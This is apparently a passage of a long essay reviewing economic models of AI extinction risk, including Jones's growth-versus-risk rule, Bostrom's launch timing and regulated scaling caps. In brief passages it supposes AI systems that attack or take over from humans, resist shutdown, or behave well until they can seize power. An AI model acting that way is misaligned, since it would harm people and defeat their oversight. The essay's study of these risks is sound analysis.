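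The researcher conceded that adding k felt "almost like cheating". Agents in ordinary economic models don't kill each other mainly because the models give them no way to do it. The aim was to make sceptics say which assumption they rejected. They might doubt that an AI could kill everyone, expect developers to give it a safer goal, or deny that language models maximise a utility function. The researcher suggested that an AI with a goal it could fully satisfy might have no reason to attack. The model can't represent such an AI because it assumes that more is always better.

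Either of two small changes reverses the result. The first is to let the attack fail and leave the AI with nothing, which makes attacking worth less than trade if the probability of failure exceeds one half. The second, suggested by one commenter, is to let people produce things. Suppose all goods must be made afresh each year, and the AI can't make people's share without them. Killing everyone then gives the AI a utility of 10 in the first year and 4 in each later year, whereas trade gives it 5 every year, so trade is better over more than six years. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the AI could win a fight and whether it could replace human labour. In the original model, the AI is certain to win and there is no production.

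### What Cowen has said since

In 2025 Cowen felt vindicated by a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. An accompanying model forecast the length of task that AI could complete. In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, Cowen praised a detailed critique of the model by the blogger titotal. Titotal pointed out that about 40% of the forecast's weight was on a curve that reaches infinity within a few years from almost any starting point. For example, if task length first doubles in six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it doubles infinitely many times within five years. Titotal also found that a simple curve with three parameters fitted the historical data equally well but gave very different predictions.

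The blogger dynomight recalls in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* that readers first cheered the scenario and then, after the critique, called for peer review. The episode supports Cowen's case for formal models better than his case for journals. Titotal could find the errors because the forecasters had published a model, and he published his critique on a blog. But the model estimated when powerful AI would arrive, not whether it would kill people.

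A formal model doesn't necessarily persuade Cowen either. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why he didn't accept a growth model that predicts explosive growth from a much larger population, Cowen answered that it relied too heavily on one factor. By March 2026 he was doubting some of his profession's methods. *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) discusses his monograph on marginalism, the style of economics that analyses small changes in costs and benefits, which he expects to dwindle as AI advances. That summer Cowen wrote that not much could stop or significantly slow AI.

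By September Cowen was instead asking worriers for predictions that people could invest in, the political writer Matthew Yglesias reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). Yglesias replied that the advice he had heard from them was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy, which matters more to an investor than a modest chance of extinction. Six days later, in *Wednesday assorted links* (2026), Cowen linked to the argument that interest rates would soar in an all-or-nothing scenario, because nobody would lend at 5% if they expected that either the stock market would boom or they would never be repaid.

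But interest rates are a poor test of the risk itself. A 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over fifty years is a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. Because a hazard works like extra discounting, it would raise interest rates by only about 0.1 percentage points. In the standard model of saving with γ = 2, expecting consumption to grow three percentage points faster each year would raise rates by six points. Low rates are therefore much better evidence against an imminent boom than against a risk of the size Carlsmith estimated.

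Some mathematicians have decided that the theory needs work. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research to found the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined its advisory panel because he doesn't know how worried to be. He agrees with Tsimerman that a treaty to slow AI would probably help far more than better theory, but calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average.

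### What a model can add

Cowen was right that people should state their assumptions precisely enough for others to criticize them. His comparison with epidemics is weaker, because an epidemiologist can estimate how fast a virus spreads from early cases and correct the estimate a week later, while there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the probability of one. Climate economists have a similar difficulty with the worst outcomes. Weitzman found that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on the probabilities of those outcomes, which the data don't settle.

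The lack of a tested model isn't evidence of safety either. Before the podcast, Cowen had argued that the effects of AI were radically uncertain. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that having no idea what will happen is no reason to assume it will be fine.

A model can show how people's choices would change the main probability even when nobody can measure it. Suppose safety research cuts Carlsmith's third probability from 40% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. But developers might respond by giving AI systems more power and watching them less closely. If that raised the fifth probability from 40% to 80%, the total would return to 5.1%. A forecaster can add such a response to the chain by hand, but an economic model can derive it from what the developers stand to gain.

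A model can also show how large a risk must be to justify a precaution. Suppose a $100 billion programme would halve the probability of extinction, and that extinction would be a loss of $600 trillion, Posner's figure. The programme is worthwhile if the risk without it is above about 0.03%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% should both support it. They may still disagree about a measure that costs far more, such as giving up decades of economic growth. In 2023, Jones studied that choice, taking the risk as given and asking how much of it people should accept in exchange for faster growth.

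## Growth against extinction: how much risk to accept

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* became the best-known economic model of the choice between growth and survival. It first circulated in November 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2024. Jones imagines that humanity can switch on a powerful AI and choose how long to run it. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, but there is a hazard rate δ of everyone dying.

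### The stopping rule

To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If people choose to run the AI for T years, they survive with probability exp(−δT), and each survivor then consumes c = c₀ exp(gT) every year for ever, where c₀ is consumption today. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

exp(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ

Running the AI a little longer has a benefit and a cost. If u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, growth adds utility at the rate g × u′(c)c for each person. The danger takes it away at the rate δ × u(c), because extinction would destroy all of it. The AI should keep running as long as the first is larger than the second, and it should stop when

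u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for an average American today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. The right side is the growth the AI produces per unit of risk. N and ρ cancel, so a patient society stops at the same point as an impatient one.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, about five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ. With today's consumption set at 1:

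| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people become 55 times richer before they stop, and they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction on the way. With γ = 2, they stop after getting 57% richer.

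If the annual hazard δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so nobody should switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The dividing line is a hazard of about 1.7% a year.

Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up". The choice matters because doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% changes the advice from forty years of AI to none, and other guesses differ by much more. For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) uses a forecasting group's judgment that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe over eighteen months. Under Jones's rule, people should start at that hazard only if the AI would multiply consumption more than 250-fold every year.

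The rule also gives a strange result when γ = 1. If the AI were ten times safer, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the rule implies that people should run it for 940 years and accept a 61% chance of extinction, nearly twice the risk they would accept from the more dangerous AI. With γ = 2, they would run it for 27 years and accept a 2.6% chance. This seems a good reason not to rely on γ = 1 for such decisions.

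The model assumes that consumption stops growing once the AI is switched off, which makes stopping look worse than it is. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, let consumption keep growing at 2% a year without AI. In the case where this made the most difference, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

A more serious assumption is that people can still switch the AI off after 4.5 or 40 years, and that the danger then ends. Much of the computer scientists' work is about why a capable system might prevent its own shutdown.

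### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Jones solves for the largest risk worth taking, so the model doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk.

Welfare now builds up over time. Let m be the share of people who die each year and b the birth rate. Future welfare then shrinks at the rate r = ρ + m − b, because deaths reduce the number of people who enjoy it and births increase that number. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and total welfare for each person alive today is

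7/r − 1/(r + g)

Jones sets m at 1%, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, and ρ − b at 1%, so r is 2%. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, it grows at 10% a year and welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. AI is worth adopting if the probability of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

If AI instead made everyone infinitely rich at once, welfare would be 350 and the acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1%, because an average American's utility is already 6 out of a possible 7 and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of the rest. Even people who expected no growth without AI should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. With γ = 3, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth is 2.6%.

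When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. If it cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and r falls to 1.5%. With 10% growth, welfare is then 466.7 − 8.7 = 458, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. With γ = 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones described the change as a rise from 4% to "25 percent or even more".

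Faster growth contributes little to this. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the acceptable risk would still be 26%. As Jones puts it, longer lives are in the same units as extinction. An extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, whereas extra consumption only moves people closer to the ceiling on utility.

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% includes the chance that nobody builds such systems. If somebody does, his remaining premises imply a risk of about 10%. That is twice what Jones's planner would accept for growth alone when γ = 2, but about a third of what the planner would accept for growth and longer lives.

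The result for longer lives also depends on how the planner counts future people. In Jones's model, the planner adds up everybody's utility, and people have children at the same rate when they live longer, so the population grows faster forever. This effect is larger when the future gets more weight. When Jones gives it more by lowering ρ − b to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls to 3% if lives stay the same length, but rises to 91% if the death rate halves.

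Jones replies that permanent population growth isn't essential. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. But the population still doubles here. If the world could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who counted every year of life equally, whoever lived it, would then gain nothing from longer lives and would accept only as much risk as economic growth alone can justify.

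*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* tries several ways of valuing a larger population. In its examples, AI makes everyone infinitely rich and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 52%, depending on how quickly the planner's valuation of additional people declines.

Another objection is that Jones sets the utility of death at zero. This is harmless when one person weighs money against a risk to their own life, because Jones chooses ū to match how people make that trade. But it means that a 10% chance of everyone dying is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. If extinction has a welfare of −325 instead of 0, which roughly doubles the loss, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to 2.5% for growth alone, and from 29% to 17% if AI also halves the death rate.

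### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, give much stricter advice. They start with a chain of events, somewhat like Carlsmith's. AI that does all economically valuable work better than people arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂, and is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it is aligned at first, there is a probability p₄ that it will not correct its own goals when circumstances change. The probability of doom is

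p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four equal one half, this is 19%. Growiec and Prettner also choose values that reproduce the public estimates of well-known people in AI, but they stress that these values are only illustrations.

They include some of the computer scientists' reasons for expecting disaster. One scenario applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to an AI whose measure of consumption leaves out something people need, such as oxygen or fresh water. The scenario describes how misalignment could kill people, but the model does not derive p₃ from it.

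Growiec and Prettner assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In their model, consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and might grow at 30% with one. If people could have most of that growth and stay in charge, they would have much less reason to risk a takeover.

With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner wants AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With γ = 1, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 45%.

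Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from different methods of setting the value of life. Jones adjusts ū whenever γ changes, so that a year of life is always worth 6 years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and keep that level the same for every γ. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At the $40,000 a year that Jones uses for an average American, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year.

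This makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption when γ = 1, but 430 years when γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years when γ = 2. With consumption of $40,000 a year, 430 years of consumption is about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000 for a year of life. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption and the rest of their model stayed the same, the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 would be about 16%, not 0.28%. The high value is a side effect of where their model puts subsistence. Humanity's survival may well be worth more than people's choices about their own small risks suggest, but that would need a separate argument.

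Their other main result holds up better. They ask what share of consumption people would give up permanently to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With γ = 1, the answer is 87.5%, and it would still be about 80% if a year of life were worth only 6 years of consumption. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption is growing at 30% a year, so people would be back at today's standard of living after about seven years.

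Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be true, but it does not follow from willingness to pay alone. As Parson said of Posner's method, the right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, a question Jones (2025) took up in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

### Counting only people now alive

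Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares them to a patient who will die without risky surgery. On average they have about 40 years left to live. If superintelligent AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, they could expect another 1,400. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

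(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97.1%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

These are the points at which life expectancy breaks even, and people may reasonably refuse such a gamble. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Yet that coin flip leaves life expectancy unchanged, and Jones's planner is indifferent to it in the example with no discounting. Discounting at 3% a year makes the distant centuries count for little and lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%.

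People could also wait while researchers make AI safer, but some would die before the launch. With 40 years left on average, the chance of dying in any one year is about 2.5%. If the risk from AI is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's delay removes about two percentage points of risk. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that has an 80% chance of success, which lowers their chance of benefiting by about two points. The best delay is therefore only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting removes five points of risk, while deaths before the launch lower the chance of benefiting by little more than one point. The best delay is then about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%. A discount rate of 3% lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

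Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers build the system, when they can study it directly. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Jones's second model can show why Bostrom accepts so much more risk. With γ = 2, 10% growth, a 1% discount rate and no births, using Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years raises the acceptable risk to 72%. Also removing the discount rate raises it to 97%. The utility of consumption still has a ceiling, but this hardly matters when success gives people 35 times as many years to live.

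Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main calculations. They consider that AI might reduce other extinction risks, such as pandemics, and describe this as equivalent to Jones's fall in the death rate, but set it aside because those risks are tiny compared with the risk from AI. In Jones's model, however, AI lowers the rate at which people ordinarily die, 1% a year, which is not tiny. Their argument holds only for a planner who cares whether humanity survives but not how long each person lives.

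Bostrom's advice would also change if future generations counted. He argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Suppose humanity would last a million years if it avoided extinction, and every year counts equally. Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to 10,000 years, as long as waiting brought no other dangers.

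In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic wrote that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would still quote it in favour of going faster. The critic added that even people now alive want more than years of healthy life, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said he was examining one part of a more complex moral view, not endorsing it as the whole. He added that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. That may be true of politics, but it doesn't justify leaving future people out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

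### One decision for everyone

All these models are about what a single planner should do for humanity, but the people affected would make different choices. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, someone who consumes twice the American average values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption. That is above the cutoff of 10, so they would refuse to start the AI even at a hazard of 1%. Someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. At a hazard of 2%, they would run the AI for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. If either person ran the AI, the other would also bear the risk.

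The people who decide how much risk to take with AI may tolerate more of it than the average person does. Jones told SIEPR that this may be true of the entrepreneurs who design AI. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, and add that rivals may push them into gambles they would rather avoid. If so, the risk a planner would accept is a poor predictor of the risk the world will take.

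Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Giving their interests extra weight, as some theories of justice require, would shorten the best delay. But he doesn't propose his timetable as a policy, because nobody controls when superintelligence arrives. An attempt to pause could come too early, or drive the work into secret military programmes, and leave people worse off than no attempt at all.

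## Delay, learning and spending on safety

Jones's planner chooses whether to run the AI but cannot make it safer. In other models, society can reduce the danger by moving researchers into safety work, holding a technology back until people understand it better, or paying for protection.

### Safety as a luxury

Before he wrote about AI, Jones (2016) asked in *Life and Growth* how a society should divide its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people get richer, the value of life may rise faster than consumption. In his later AI model with γ = 2, doubling an average American's consumption more than quadruples the monetary value of a year of life. When the value of life rises faster than consumption, society shifts its effort towards safety, and the best rate of consumption growth may be far below what is feasible, in some cases zero.

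*Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, models a society that is not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety when it develops technologies that could destroy it. The risk rises, then falls as the society gets richer, and the years around the peak are a "time of perils". Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run, because the society becomes richer and safer sooner.

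This depends on what happens to the risk when the whole economy gets bigger, which Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft calls the scale effect. Suppose the hazard is proportional to C^1.2/H, where C is the output of consumption goods and H the output of safety goods. If both double, the hazard rises by 15%, so safety output has to grow faster than consumption to keep the hazard steady. With a moderate scale effect, people eventually choose to do this as they get richer, but if the effect is strong enough, catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

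Carl Shulman objected in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that Aschenbrenner's model treats risk as something humanity chooses collectively, whereas a country afraid of being conquered may build dangerous weapons however rich it is. Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to consumption, although the worst risks plausibly come from technology, as Harris (2023) describes in *Summary*.

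### When going faster is safer

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, then reworked the argument with Aschenbrenner so that the danger did depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with state risk, which builds up with the time people spend at each level of technology. The total hazard is

the sum, over all levels of technology, of (hazard at that level) × (time spent there)

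Suppose that, at today's pace, it would take the next 50 years to get through a stage of technology that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and that everything after it is safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 39%. If progress goes twice as fast, the dangerous stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 22%. If progress stops halfway, the annual risk continues forever and catastrophe is eventually certain. People living through an acceleration might still think it was making things worse, because the most dangerous technologies would reach them sooner.

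Speeding up doesn't help if advanced technology stays dangerous, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed. The argument also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures improve independently and divide the hazard by (1 + t)². If k = 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of survival, but if k = 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. A proposal to slow AI while safety research continues is closer to this counterexample than to a slowdown of all technology.

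Trammell and Aschenbrenner next let a planner respond to the danger. Technology allows consumption of up to A, and people consume a share x of this, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard is

δ = (a constant) × A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1

The planner should keep cutting x until the consumption lost in another small cut is worth as much as the reduction in risk. This gives

δ = u′(C)C/(βV)

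where C is consumption and V is the value of humanity's future. The richer people are, the less risk they tolerate.

With γ = 2, u′(C)C is 1/C, and V has an upper limit. An example with α = 1 and β = 2 treats V as constant and starts when the planner first finds it worthwhile to give up consumption for safety. Once technology has advanced eightfold, people give up three quarters of what they could consume. They still consume twice as much as at the start, and the hazard has halved, whereas without those sacrifices it would have risen eightfold. With γ = 1, the hazard falls only about as fast as 1/t, so slowly that catastrophe is still certain eventually.

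The planner strengthens the case for acceleration, because acceleration brings forward a future in which people choose to be safe. But Shulman's objection applies here too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if public policy fails badly enough.

It can also do so if progress is dangerous in itself. Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, is the danger of each advance to a new level, such as an experiment that might go wrong. If humanity runs twenty experiments that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 18%, whether they take ten years or fifty. Slowing down only postpones the remaining experiments, though stopping for good would avoid them.

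Rushing might also make each experiment more dangerous. Then, according to a passage of the latest version that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, faster growth increases step risk, but the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk at all. Let v be the speed of progress relative to today. Slower progress prolongs the state risk in the 50-year example, which is 0.5/v in total. Suppose the step risk is 0.05v. The total hazard is then

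0.5/v + 0.05v

The modelled chance of catastrophe is 42% if progress continues at today's speed. It falls to a low of 27% at about 3.2 times that speed, then rises back to 42% at ten times.

In that latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. It could still be lower than today's. If the state risk in the example were a hundred times smaller, the safest speed would be about a third of the current one. Whether to speed up or slow down AI therefore depends on how much more or less dangerous it is to keep using today's systems than to build the next ones.

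### Waiting to find out

Delay may also help people learn how dangerous a technology is. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time, as Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Jones notes that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it can be best to delay a technology if its costs are irreversible.

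An example shows why adoption would be gradual. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, evidence of the danger has a 50% chance of appearing each year, whether or not anybody uses the technology. A sector of the economy that adopts it gains 1 if it is safe and permanently loses L if it is dangerous. Adopting is worthwhile on average if the odds that the technology is safe are better than L to 1. The odds start at 4 to 1 and double with every year that brings no bad news. Sectors that would lose less than 4 can therefore adopt immediately, those that would lose less than 8 after one year, and those that would lose less than 16 after two. A sector that could undo most of the damage has a small L and goes early. (These thresholds are slightly too permissive, because they ignore the chance that next year's news will save a sector from a mistake.)

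The economist Joshua Gans found that when learning comes from using the technology, it generally favours faster adoption. In the example, suppose that nobody learns anything until some sector adopts. A sector with an L of 5 loses 0.2 on average by going first. But if its experience shows ten other sectors whether the technology is safe, each can adopt only if it is, which is worth 0.8 on average to each of them. Early adoption is then worth 7.8 in total across all eleven sectors.

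Both arguments assume that people will get some warning of the danger and survive it. An AI system that behaves well until it can seize power would give no warning, and each year without an incident would make people more confident than they should be. Testing an AI that might kill everyone also differs from testing a drug on a small group, because people outside the trial could die too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and the scaling can't be reversed. Both the firm and the regulator learn as the scale increases and as time passes, and the firm may know more than the regulator. The firm also has a stronger incentive to scale up than is best for society, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

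Suppose the next increase in scale is worth +10 to society if the technology is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, while the firm counts only a tenth of the harm, or −3. Society should stop if the probability of danger is above 25%, but the firm will stop only if it is above 77%. Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a cap that the regulator adjusts as it learns. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. If the regulator estimates the probability of danger at 20%, it allows the increase. If the firm still holds back, it must have evidence that the probability is above 77%, so stopping is also best for society.

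This is why the cap gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. A firm that knows nothing extra can do no better for society than the regulator's plan, and a firm that knows more will depart from the plan only by going slower, when it has bad news. Some other rules offer the same guarantee, such as one that also pays firms to scale up to the cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel those payments, because they discourage firms from stopping when they should. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only rule that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

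The result would not hold for a firm that was more cautious than society, for example because it would pay for all the damage but receive little of the benefit. Such a firm might hold back a safe technology. The cap also doesn't use a firm's private evidence that a technology is safe, since a regulator that can't check the evidence has to ignore it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They show that the result still holds if people can make a dangerous technology safe over time, as long as this is no easier at larger scales.

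### Paying for less risk

Protection of this kind costs money, and Jones asks how much of it is worth buying. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

This is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts this was the ideal amount.

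Jones's model also allows for how much risk the money would remove. In his baseline, AI carries a one-off extinction risk of 1% in ten years' time, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × exp(−6.9s)

Jones finds that the best s is 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also ran the model 10 million times with different values. In 65.1% of the runs, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33.1% it should spend nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. These figures ignore future generations. If Jones gives modest weight to one future generation the size of today's population,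 the share of runs that justify spending at least 1% rises to 84.2%.

These results look too high, because the model appears to count only one of the ten years of spending as a cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but by Jones's own figures, removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of GDP. With the full cost counted, the risk must be ten times as large to justify the same spending. Jones's answer of 8.3% of GDP for a 0.5% risk becomes the answer for a 5% risk, and 15.8% becomes the answer for a 10% risk. At his baseline risk of 1%, the first dollar would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, so society should spend nothing.

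The case for large spending then depends on believing in a larger risk, which many people do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although those estimates weren't limited to the next ten years. His simpler calculation of $100,000 per person isn't affected, but it gives the most people should pay to remove the entire risk, not what they should pay for a programme that removes a third of it.

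Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that convincing people of the danger may not make them spend more on preventing it. Suppose a family cares about its descendants as much as about itself and stays the same size. Individual deaths give it no reason to discount the future, because each person who dies is replaced by someone who will enjoy what the family has saved, but extinction would leave no one to enjoy it. If the family believes the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for 61% of its value. At 5% a year, it counts for 8%. People who think extinction is more likely are therefore less willing to invest in anything whose benefits come late, including prevention.

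Whether a larger risk makes safety work more valuable depends on whether the risk recurs. If the same risk returns every year and nothing else makes people discount the future, humanity can expect 100 more years at an annual risk of 1% and 50 at 2%. Halving the risk adds 100 years in the first case but only 50 in the second, so the benefit is smaller when the risk is larger. In Jones's model, however, the risk comes only once, and a programme that removes a given fraction of it is worth twice as much if the risk is twice as large.

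The paradox also weakens if people can end the danger completely. With an ordinary discount rate of 2% on top of the risk, ending a 1% annual risk raises the value of the future from 33 years of present welfare to 50, while ending a 2% risk raises it from 25 to 50. Growiec and Prettner make a similar exception for people who believe that a particular measure will work, since approving it also lowers the risk they expect to face. Warnings about AI may therefore persuade more people when they come with a credible remedy.

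### Who gives up the computing power

For an AI company, much of the cost of safety research is computing power that it could have used for something else. Gan compares taking that computing power from serving customers with taking it from research on more capable models. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and he again puts the risk of catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control, at 75%. The company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

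If customers give up computing power, every new model still arrives on time. If capability research gives it up, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but the company spends longer at each level, which adds state risk. Customers also have to wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up when it finishes.

Gan's answer depends on how much of that computing power can go to customers. If all of it can, their share will rise from 45% to 95%, which makes finishing on time so valuable to them that they do better to provide the resources for safety themselves. If none of it can, perhaps because the company built it for training, their share will stay at 45% and capability research should contribute as well. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5%.

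In the scenario, if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and safety researchers get the computing power early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it falls to 14%.

In Gan's model it is best to spend on safety early, whereas Jones and Aschenbrenner recommend in their growth models that people move resources into safety as they get richer. The danger in Gan's model ends after a couple of years, and what researchers learn early protects against every later AI model. Learning also depends on the share of computing power that safety research receives, not the amount, so waiting for more chips doesn't help.

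### A ceiling, a deadline and an unknown number

A regulator might want to promise that the risk will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and also that no advance will be delayed so long that a rival could overtake the leading company. Gan examines whether the regulator can keep both promises when the maximum delay is 12 months and the ceiling is close to one proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model represents the rival only through the 12-month limit, so the rival doesn't react to what others do.

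The hazard at any moment is

(state risk per month + step risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves.

Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in the scenario would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling on state risk is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of about 4.8%. Safety research therefore has to reduce the model's state risk by a factor of about 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.

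If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, Gan estimates that each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction then takes at least

5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17.2 months

If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, the reduction takes 17.2 months (with the unrounded figures). The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus 12 of delay. If the research is only half as productive, each halving takes 5.9 months and the reduction takes more than 34, so the regulator has to break one of its promises. It might keep both only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the estimate.

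Making the ceiling twice as strict adds only one halving, which raises the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.67. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, and the ceiling stays the same, the final model needs only about 3.6 halvings, and a productivity of 0.35 might be enough.

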